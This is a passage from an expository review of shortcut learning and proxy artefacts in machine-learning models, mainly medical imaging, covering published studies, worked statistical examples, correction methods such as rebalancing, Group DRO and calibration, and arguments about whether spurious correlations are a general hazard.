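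| Princeton University list, May 2024 | Studies with leakage | 1,014, in the 20 reviews that give a total | 560 (648 with the other reviews) | That leakage is common where researchers look | A rate for proxy artefacts, or for fields nobody reviewed |
| Arp and colleagues | Papers with spurious correlations | 30 | 6 | That leading work contains them | Cases in papers that gave too little detail |
| Yu and colleagues | Algorithms that did worse on outside data | 86 | 70, of which 21 by at least 0.10 | That published scores tend to be too high for other hospitals | Why they fell |
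| Suleman and colleagues | Change in AUC on outside data | 6 studies, not all reporting AUC | Median fall of about 0.03 | That recent falls can be small | The typical fall, or its cause |
| Won and colleagues | Planted cues that took over a network | More than 100 features examined, 5 reported | 2 | Which cues networks pick up most easily | How often such cues occur naturally |

### How known cases reach the literature

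None of these studies drew datasets at random, tested each for a fixed list of cues, and reported the clean datasets as well as the affected ones. The published cases may therefore make proxy artefacts look more or less common than they are.

As an invented example, suppose 400 of 1,000 datasets contain a serious proxy artefact. Researchers audit the 50 they find most suspicious. Of these, 40 have an artefact, and the researchers' tests detect 30. The other 20 datasets appear clean, but clean results are hard to publish, so only five of those audits are published. Someone who read the published audits would find artefacts in 30 of 35 datasets, or 86%. Someone who counted known cases against all datasets would get 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Neither could work out the true rate of 40% from the published record.

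Work outside clinical records has come closer to measuring how common proxy artefacts are, because some studies have reported every case they examined, including those where no problem appeared. Poliak and colleagues did this for ten collections of sentence pairs, and Howard and colleagues for 58 tissue-slide features. Neither set was a random sample.

Even better counting could not prove a claim about every model. If researchers examined 30 randomly chosen datasets and found a proxy artefact in all of them, up to about 10% of datasets could still be clean, because at that rate a sample of 30 would include no clean ones about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Proving that a dataset is clean would be just as hard, because a test can only rule out the cues that someone thought to include. Caruana's claim is therefore hard to confirm or refute. It is supported by his long experience and unusually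 good tools for seeing what models learn, which is some evidence, but weaker than a count.

### Tanks, wolves and huskies

Much of the popular evidence for proxy artefacts consists of stories. In the most famous one, researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It seems to work perfectly, but all the tank photographs were taken in one kind of weather and the rest in another, so the network has only learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. In some versions, the difference is the time of day instead of the weather.

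Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story going back to 1992, along with two anecdotes about neural networks from the 1960s, and concludes that the incident "probably never happened". The versions contradict one another and usually give no source. jefftk's blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 text, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, which already introduces the story as a "legend". The LessWrong discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences* found no earlier version in print and noted that a 1998 retelling warned that the story might be apocryphal.

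Nobody can prove that no such network existed, but a story without a named team, a dataset or a result is not evidence of how often such failures happen, even after thirty years of retelling. The failure is possible, as the COVID-19 networks showed when they learned to recognise the archive an X-ray came from. Those networks are the better example because other researchers can download the images and check.

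Another often-cited example is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The value of this demonstration as evidence depends on how its makers chose the photographs. If they deliberately picked wolves in snow and huskies on bare ground, the classifier, like the networks in SpurBreast, shows what a model does with a planted cue. If the snow got in by accident, the classifier is a single natural case that became famous because it was so striking. Either way, it should add at most one to any count of proxy artefacts, however many articles repeat it.

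## Why proxies are hard to foresee and to find

Clearing a medical dataset of proxy artefacts is harder than spotting the snow behind a wolf, which anyone can see once they think to look for it. A developer could inspect the images, list the suspicious features, pick the most accurate model, use a tool to explain its outputs, and correct whatever turns up. Researchers have found a weakness in each of these steps, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

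### Cues that people cannot see

Radiologists generally assume that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Networks trained on chest CT scans achieved AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 on outside data.

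The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. However, a network trained on images with an equal mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75, so disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest. Balancing a dataset often leaves fewer images to learn from, which may also have lowered the AUC.

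Gichoya and colleagues then damaged the images to see when the networks would fail.

| What the network received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| X-rays at 160 by 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays at 4 by 4 pixels | Still better than chance |

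They also trained networks on filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks predicted race well from either kind of image. After heavy high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it. Networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole.

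Later work casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that the networks were not using stand-ins for race, such as differences in imaging. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded all the structure in 298,827 X-rays and kept only the share of pixels at each shade of grey. These shares alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect the prediction, partly because of biases in the original clinical datasets. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe the differences between two sets of images in words, attributes most of the ability to predict race to non-biological confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that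 networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, did not transfer well between institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders.

Image acquisition is unlikely to explain all of Gichoya and colleagues' results, since they held up for networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine. Even when a method points to a specific feature, experts may not be able to explain it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that a higher collarbone made a network less likely to predict that a patient was Black. A panel of experts suspected a link with the direction of the X-ray beam, but that link should have produced the opposite effect. They suggested that an unusual mix of patients in the training data might be responsible.

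The main objection is that a network can recognise race without using it to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to detect diseases, froze it, and tested how well its internal representation of each X-ray predicted race. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to recognise race. They also cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in disease models as in a network trained on everyday photographs. Glocker and colleagues also found that apparent gaps in diagnosis between racial groups tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

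Other results suggest that diagnostic models use demographic cues. MIT News (2024) reported that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a foundation model encoded more information about race than radiologists could see. The model tended to miss disease in groups such as Black patients and women, and its disparities between groups were larger than the radiologists'. These are correlations, and a third factor such as image quality could produce both the encoding and the gap. The evidence is very good that images contain cues people can't see, but mixed on how much diagnostic models depend on demographic cues.

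Race is also much easier to deal with than an invisible cue that nobody has recorded. Many hospitals record race, so a developer can test for its influence without being able to see it in the image.

### Too many candidates and too few records

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes how networks can also predict smoking and blood pressure from retinal photographs, and how much pain patients feel from knee X-rays. Any of these could become a shortcut in a dataset where it happens to correlate with the label.

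Combinations of features make the list even longer. A dataset with 100 recorded features has 4,950 pairs. If none of the pairs mattered, a developer who tested them all at the usual 5% significance level would still get about 250 false alarms.

Most candidates are not recorded. In Gichoya and colleagues' data, race was unknown for 28% of the patients in CheXpert and 15% of those in MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. They left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded that group differently. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, most existing AI datasets lack the information needed to check a model's performance in subgroups, and missing clinical confounders are a common problem.

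CheXpert has no labels for chest drains, although drains are among the best-known artefacts in radiology. Kina and Petersen had to train a drain detector on a subset labelled by other researchers. It had an AUC of 0.84 on a test set of 60 images, and they discarded every X-ray on which it was uncertain. They could do this only because they already knew that drains were a problem.

A developer may not need a complete list of possible proxies, however. The same ones recur, including the hospital, the machine, devices on the patient, test orders and the wording of questions. Zhao and colleagues' clinician warned about drains before the agent had trained the pneumothorax model. When Won and colleagues planted five perfect cues in breast scans, their networks came to depend entirely on only two, so many associations in a dataset may do little harm. A short list drawn from past failures is therefore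 worth having. Developers cannot estimate from the published cases what share of artefacts it would catch, because those cases supplied its items.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

If one model relies on a proxy artefact and another doesn't, a developer might hope that the better one would score higher. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why it may not. Training looks for a model *f* with a low expected error on the training distribution *P*,

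R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where ℓ measures how far the prediction *f*(*X*) is from the label *Y*. The task is underspecified if many models have nearly the same low error. The training procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, depending on details such as the random numbers it starts from.

As an invented example, suppose a sign of disease *s* and a chest drain *d* always occur together in the training data, so both are 1 for diseased patients and 0 for healthy ones. A model gives each patient the score

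*ws* + (1 − *w*)*d*.

Diseased patients score 1 and healthy ones score 0 whatever the value of *w*. A held-out set can't distinguish models with different values of *w* because it contains the same pairing of drains and disease. In an emergency department, where nobody has a drain yet, diseased patients score only *w*. With an alert threshold of 0.5, a model finds all of them if *w* = 0.9 and none if *w* = 0.1.

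D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the artefact. Asthma in the pneumonia records is an example of structural failure, because any model that ignored the asthmatics' low death rate would fit the records worse. When a task is underspecified, a sound model with an equally good score may exist, but the developer can't identify it from the score.

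One of their experiments used a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions on photographs from four types of camera, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The ten versions performed much alike on new photographs from the same sources, but their AUCs varied more on a fifth type of camera. The fifth set was small (287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test), which would increase the variation anyway, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two versions with almost identical calibration on the first four cameras had clearly different calibration on the fifth.

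This experiment shows that versions with equal scores can behave differently, but not that any of them relied on a proxy artefact. A text experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to showing that. They trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions' scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested each version on sentences such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking", and measured how strongly its judgements correlated with the actual share of women in each job. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to the versions' accuracy (rank correlation 0.21).

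If accuracy does not require the shortcut, a developer can train several versions and keep the one that does best on a test that breaks the link between the cue and the label, losing little or no accuracy. But someone has to build that test. In the language experiment, that took a researcher who suspected that gender was the cue, and in the retina experiment, it took photographs from a camera that the developers had set aside.

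### Explaining a model to someone who suspects nothing

Explanation tools are meant to show what a trained model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Concept activation measures a model's sensitivity to a concept, which the user typically defines with example pictures. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

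Adebayo and colleagues added artefacts to image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether each tool would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know what the artefact was. The tools were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

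Gichoya and colleagues had a similar experience with networks that predicted race. Their attribution maps highlighted no consistent region, and the networks still had AUCs of at least 0.67 after the researchers covered the highlighted areas.

These tools have had successes, though. DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps to find the markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays. Those cues were visible and confined to one place, and the researchers confirmed them by editing the images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanation tools may work for unknown cues. It scores tools by comparing their explanations of models with and without a planted signal. That is a fair way to rank tools, but a developer who suspects nothing has no clean model to use for comparison.

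*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes a newer method for detecting reliance on cues that people can't see. It compares the audited network with two others, one trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. For each network, it ranks regions of the images by importance. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than it should, the network may be using sex as a shortcut. In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure responded to how strongly the attribute and the label were associated in training. To use the method, someone must already suspect that sex is a shortcut and have recorded it for every patient.

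### Corrections that open another route

Suppose a developer finds that a network relies on a marker in the corner of the film, and covers it up. If the shape of the film's border also differs between hospitals, the network may have ignored the border while the marker was available, and may now use it as the easiest remaining cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues documented this in 2023 and called it the Whac-a-Mole effect, where reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Steinmann and colleagues add that the usual evaluation of a correction could miss this, because it checks whether the model still uses the known shortcut, not whether it now uses relevant features.

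*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on data with two cues at once. In one experiment, a network classified brain scans as coming from younger or older adults, and both sex and the source study were correlated with age group. In another, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cues were sex and age. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

| Training method | Brain scans, correlations as in training | Brain scans, reversed | X-rays, correlations as in training | X-rays, reversed |
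|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 27.2% | 82.6% | 42.6% |
| Correction for one cue | 74.4% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 51.0% |
| Correction for both cues | 84.2% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 70.4% |
| Rebalancing for both cues | 91.8% | 81.9% | 77.7% | 70.3% |

Correcting for one cue left the networks no better than guessing when both correlations reversed, but no worse than ordinary training did. The second cue may therefore have stayed in use without gaining influence. *MiMu* (2025) suggests, as one possible explanation of its results, that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one makes a model rely less on the strong one, but it describes the interactions as unknown. The Whac-a-Mole effect is a risk, but it may not be inevitable.

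A correction can also put the confounder back into the data. In confound regression, a standard technique in medical research, the researcher predicts each feature from the confounder with a straight-line fit and subtracts the prediction. Hamdan, Love and colleagues found in *Confound-leakage* (2023) that this can make a model's predictions more confounded than before.

In an invented example, 52% of people with depression and 48% of other people have a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0. When the confounder has two values, the technique subtracts each group's average.

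| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 0 − 0.52 = −0.52 |
| Other people | 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 | 0 − 0.48 = −0.48 |

The original feature was almost useless for predicting depression. After the correction, each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree can identify everyone with depression. The correction doesn't help a linear model, because the two groups now have the same average.

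Hamdan and colleagues found a real case in a model that diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech. The data covered 126 people and 6,016 speech features. A random forest's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out depression alone. The correction had leaked the depression scores into the features, probably through their skewed distributions, but a researcher could easily have thought it had uncovered the true signal. When the team shuffled each speech feature among the people, which destroyed any information about ADHD, and then regressed out the depression score, the AUC was still 0.84. A model trained on the corrected features could wrongly diagnose ADHD in people who are depressed.

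This is a fault of one technique combined with flexible models, not of correction in general. Logistic regression did not benefit from leakage in Hamdan and colleagues' tests. The shuffling test takes little work, but it missed the leak in one of their simulations, and they know of no procedure that can definitively rule out a leak.

### What a correction needs to know

Most corrections try to stop a model from using the link between the cue and the label. Rebalancing does this by changing the training data. If 950 diseased patients have a drain and 50 do not, the developer can show the network each of the 50 nineteen times as often, and do the same for the rare healthy patients with drains. The drain then no longer predicts disease. The drawbacks are that a few patients strongly influence the model and training can take longer. In Fay and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, rebalancing increased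 the size of the training set by 224%.

Group-weighted training keeps the data as they are but changes what counts as success. A method called Group DRO sorts patients into groups by label and cue, such as "collapsed lung, no drain", and minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of L*g*(θ),

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and L*g* is the average error in group *g*. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains one network, gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong, and trains again. Those cases are often the ones in which the cue and the label disagree, so the developer needs to know the groups only in the validation data.

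Feature disentanglement works inside the network. It splits the network's internal description of an image into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the cue, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

L = L(classification) + λ D(*z*₁, *z*₂).

D measures the dependence and λ sets its weight. An adversarial version trains a second network to predict the cue from the description, and penalises the first network when the second succeeds.

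Calibration by group leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. The method that Kina and Petersen proposed in September 2026 converts each group's scores to a common disease rate. In terms of odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), the principle is

new odds = old odds × odds(common rate) / odds(group's rate in training).

Suppose that 75% of the training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one, and that scores are adjusted to a common rate of 50%. Before the adjustment, a new patient with a drain scores 0.60 and one without scores 0.40. The adjustment lowers the first patient's odds from 1.5 to 0.5, a score of 0.33. It raises the second patient's odds from 0.67 to 2, a score of 0.67, so the patient without a drain now ranks higher.

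| Method | Must the developer know the cue in the training data? | Must the user know it for each new patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Yes | No |
| Group DRO | Yes | No |
| Just Train Twice | Only in the validation data | No |
| Feature disentanglement | Yes | No |
| Calibration by group, after training | Only in the validation data | Yes |

All five require someone to name the cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a result by Lin and colleagues that shortcuts cannot, in general, be identified without such extra information, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. For example, a shadow on the lung and a mark on the film might predict pneumonia equally well. The shadow might come from the disease and the mark from the hospital, or the shadow might come from the way one hospital positions its patients and the mark from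 someone who had seen the diagnosis. The data would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge from outside the data.

### How well the corrections work

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) benchmarked several of these methods. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex. Another was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans, where the cue was an artificial pattern added to the images. The cue and the label agreed in 95% of the training images and disagreed in 95% of the images in the reversed test.

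| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, original test | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
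| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure the dependence D. On the X-rays, simple rebalancing produced most of the improvement, and distance correlation achieved little without it. Mutual information did well by itself but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 for rebalancing. On the eye scans, the original test set could not reveal the problem because none of its images contained the artificial pattern.

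Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation in training, measured as the share of cases with the cue that also had the target label. On a third task, handwritten digits, the corrections brought no substantial gain until this share passed 85%. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A network that depends little on a cue loses little performance when the cue reverses, so limited gains at moderate correlations don't mean that the methods failed. But a developer with a moderately confounded dataset should not expect a correction to improve the score much, and can't use a small improvement as evidence that the data were clean.

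The benchmark tested every method under the best possible conditions, because the researchers had chosen a single cue and labelled it on every image. Müller and Berens warn that controlling for one confounder does not rule out other shortcuts.

Kina and Petersen's calibration avoids retraining, so it also works with foundation models whose weights the developer can't change. They compared methods by the harmonic mean of two AUCs, one on images where drain and disease went together and one on images where they did not. This mean is low if either AUC is low. Calibration raised it from 0.37 to 0.73 for an ordinary network, while deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer on balanced data, reached 0.56. The differences are large, but the test set had only 100 images, and drains were the only cue.

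Calibration also can't make the network better at telling which patients in the emergency department are ill. None of them has a drain yet, so the same formula applies to everyone. It raises all their scores without changing their order, so the AUC stays the same. Calibration can still repair comparisons between patients with and without drains, and it can stop an alert threshold from being too high for those without.

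Some corrections need only a rough idea of where the cue might be. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs without giving the network anyone's race. On outside data, the AUC for predicting race from the disease model fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease hardly changed (0.742 and 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but the AUC for disease fell to 0.696. On images from the same source as the training data, neither method much changed how well the model encoded race. *Drop the shortcuts* alters images during training and testing to disguise demographic information. Such methods might weaken a cue that nobody has named, but the researchers still needed patients' demographic details to check whether the methods had worked.

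### Artefacts found before use

Developers sometimes find artefacts in time. The pneumonia group found the asthma rule before any patient went home because of it, and a glass-box model later exposed the chest-pain pattern, which nobody had been looking for. This is the best answer to the claim that a tool can't reveal an unsuspected cue. A readable model displays every term, so the user only has to recognise a wrong one. But users can still miss patterns that look reasonable. The asthma term would have looked reasonable if only half the asthmatics had received intensive care. Plotting each feature also doesn't help much when the features are pixels.

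Automated screens can check for more possible proxies than a person can. Lengerich and colleagues' tests search every risk curve for jumps and reversals without anyone having to specify a threshold, but they would miss a treatment that lowers risk smoothly. *RadDiff* can suggest differences between groups of images that nobody had listed beforehand, but someone still has to test whether a model uses them.

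Checklists help catch known faults. Arp and colleagues checked 30 leading security papers against a list of ten pitfalls and found spurious correlations in six. Those papers had already passed peer review, so a systematic check can catch what expert readers overlook, although here it did so only after publication. A checklist could also include stratified tests and two other kinds that D'Amour and colleagues describe: contrastive tests, which edit one detail of an input to see whether the output changes, and shifted tests, which use data that differ from the training data in some chosen way. But to design a stratified or contrastive test, someone must already suspect a particular proxy. Manual screening of exam questions had the same weakness, since people looked for the flaws they already knew.

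Testing a model on data that differ from its training data can reveal a problem before anyone knows the cause. Photographs from a fifth camera revealed differences among the ten retina models even though nobody had identified a cue. This method works only if the association doesn't hold in the new data, and the asthma pattern would hold at any hospital that treats asthmatics intensively. One of the researchers in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* recommends training on local data. That avoids a mismatch between hospitals but would not remove the asthma pattern, because the hospital's own records contain it.

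## Whether proxy artefacts are a general hazard of observational data

Proxy artefacts have turned up in hospital records, X-rays, tissue slides, photographs and exam questions. Steinmann and colleagues add a case from a factory, where models that predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing gave more weight to production speed, which was irrelevant, than to the forces applied to the metal. So wide a spread suggests a common cause, and there is a general argument for one. It has four premises:

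1. In observational data, nearly everything is correlated with nearly everything else.
2. A model uses whatever predicts the label, and often whichever cue is easiest to learn.
3. The data record past decisions as well as the state of the world.
4. People use the model to change those decisions, or use it in a different setting.

If all four premises hold, part of what a model learns will fail in use, even if nobody made a mistake in collecting the data. But they differ in strength, and the last does not hold for every model.

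### Nearly everything is correlated

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the small correlations between almost any two traits that researchers measure in people. These correlations are real and do not come from sampling error. Income, for example, affects diet, housing, schooling and how soon a person sees a doctor, so these are all correlated.

Large datasets make such links detectable. In a sample of *n* people, a correlation of size *r* lies about *r*√*n* standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.02 is therefore only 0.2 standard errors from zero in a study of 100 people, which is too small to detect, but 20 standard errors in the records of a million.

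A single correlation of that size is a weak predictor, but a model can combine many of them. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in 52% of ill people and 48% of healthy ones. Used alone, it gives an AUC of 0.52. A hundred such features, if independent of one another within each group, together give an AUC of about 0.71.

Another argument for the premise is purely mathematical. Ramsey theory shows that any sufficiently large structure must contain regular patterns, however disorderly it is. A simpler result of the same kind needs only counting. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to fill in a yes-or-no column for ten patients, so in a table with 1,025 such columns, at least two must be identical, even if every entry was a coin toss.

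Correlations that exist only because a table is large do not persist in new data. If two columns of coin tosses happen to match, the chance that they also match for the next ten patients is 1 in 1,024, so a held-out test set would expose the coincidence. Such correlations matter mainly when a dataset has far more features than people. The speech data that Hamdan and colleagues used to study ADHD covered 126 people and 6,016 features. If all those features were unrelated to the diagnosis and to each other, the strongest correlation between any one of them and the diagnosis would still typically be about 0.34.

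Correlations that have a cause, unlike those that arise by chance, become easier to detect with more patients and still appear in a held-out set. Most proxy artefacts are of this kind, which is why ordinary tests miss them. The mathematical argument therefore adds little to the case for a general hazard, because the correlations it guarantees are the ones developers already know how to remove. The crud factor supports the case better, but it shows only that cues are plentiful, not that they mislead.

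### Is every word a spurious cue?

For language, some researchers have gone further. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore satisfy

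p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5

for every word *x*ᵢ when there are two equally common labels *y*. In other words, no single word should help anyone guess the answer.

Gardner and colleagues accept that whether relying on the word "amazing" is a problem depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to sort film reviews accurately can sensibly use the word, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

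They explain how such correlations arise with a simple model of a biased writer. The writer thinks of examples at random, but discards any negative example containing a certain word with probability *r* and thinks of another. The share of positive examples among those containing the word is then 1 / (2 − *r*). If the writer discards 7.7% of those negative examples, the share is 52% instead of 50%.

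To detect such a bias, they use the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / *n*),

where p̂ is the observed share of a label among the *n* examples that contain the word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. For a word found in 10,000 examples, 52% of them positive where 50% is expected, z = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4. With only 100 examples, the same bias gives a z of 0.4.

Testing every word requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, with a correction that requires a z-score of about 5. A word with a 52% share would pass that threshold at about 15,600 examples. The test therefore finds more artefacts as a dataset grows, even if the dataset's writers are no more biased. In a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI, the test flagged far fewer words.

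The researchers also tested whether models pick up these slight biases. They gave a trained model single words and compared its predictions for the 50 words most associated with each label in SNLI with those for the 50 least associated. The average predicted probability of the label was higher for the most associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The words included common ones such as "for" and "near". In a much smaller dataset, with a different model, the difference was 2.2 points. A single word is an unnatural input, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment shows what the model associates with a word more clearly than how it treats the word in a sentence.

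Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all these correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both associated with praise in a set of restaurant reviews. If the reviewers had disliked pizza, the association between "pizza" and praise would have reversed, but it is much harder to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as an insult. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the opinion positive, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not.

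*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced a formal version of this distinction, called counterfactual invariance. Counterfactual invariance requires that a model's prediction not change when an irrelevant part of the input changes. Changing the dish named in a review does not change the reviewer's opinion, so a correlation between the two is spurious in the causal sense.

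A word can also have no correlation with the label and still matter. Take four equally common phrases:

| Phrase | Opinion |
|---|---|
| was delicious | positive |
| was disappointing | negative |
| wasn't delicious | negative |
| wasn't disappointing | positive |

Each word appears in one positive and one negative phrase, so the dataset passes the test for bias. Yet replacing any single word with its alternative reverses the opinion. Eisenstein shows that this balance is a rare special case, and concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports this reply, arguing that most suspect features in language tasks do affect the label.

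Eisenstein's objection refutes the claim that every such correlation is equally spurious, at least for anyone who wants predictions rather than a test of understanding. But it leaves developers with more work, because the z statistic, which can list suspicious words automatically, would list both "pizza" and "amazing". Someone has to know what the words mean and how the reviews came to be written to tell them apart.

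### Why models take the easy cue

Steinmann and colleagues base their definition of a shortcut on that of Geirhos and colleagues, who define it as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. Ordinary training cannot penalise such a solution, because it only compares outputs with labels. This explains why a model may use a shortcut, but not why it would use one instead of a sound feature that predicts equally well.

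Models rely on proxy artefacts partly because training favours features with larger values. Suppose a faint shadow on the lung and a bright marker both predict disease perfectly in the training data. The shadow has the value +1 or −1, and the marker +3 or −3. A logistic regression starts with both weights at zero and changes each in proportion to the size of its feature, so the marker's weight is always three times the shadow's. The marker's value is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. When the two disagree on a new image, the marker determines the prediction.

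Steinmann and colleagues list further reasons why models learn shortcuts. Models tend to rely on a cue that is less noisy than the relevant feature, and a very large network may memorise the few training examples that lack the cue instead of learning the relevant feature from them. They also cite work in which models learned a shortcut that was no easier than the proper solution, so ease is not the whole explanation.

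Won and colleagues' breast-scan experiment is the clearest test of this preference, since the networks came to rely entirely on two of five perfect cues. The premise therefore holds as a description of what models tend to do, but it doesn't imply that they will use every cue in the data.

### Past decisions and later use

Hospital records clearly satisfy the third premise, since the hour at which a doctor ordered a blood test often predicted survival better than the result did. Many other observational datasets reflect fewer human decisions. For example, an automatic wildlife camera photographs whatever walks past, and people decide little beyond where to put it.

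Even when decisions stay the same, a model can fail because the setting is different. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, describe models trained on pictures from three camera locations and tested at a fourth. The test pictures that resembled the training data showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. In other test pictures, the animals were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and models that did better at the training locations tended to do worse on these.

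A change of decisions and a change of setting need different tests. New data from another hospital or camera can reveal that a model depends on its original setting, but can't show what would happen if doctors stopped giving a treatment that every hospital in the data gives. Neither concern applies when people use a forecast in the setting that produced the data and their use of it doesn't alter the outcome.

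### The case for using every feature

Someone who accepts all the evidence on proxy artefacts could still argue that, for most practical predictions, a developer should use every available feature and not worry about causes. Forecasting requires only an association that lasts. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, and discarding its readings would not improve a weather forecast.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested that view on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one setting. For each task, they selected a set of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a larger set that arguably do. They then trained many kinds of model on each set and on all the features.

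In the diabetes task, for example, the new setting consisted of people of a different race. Four of the 25 features counted as causal, including education and past smoking, and 17 counted as arguably causal, including obesity. Another six, such as high blood pressure, are more likely to be consequences of diabetes.

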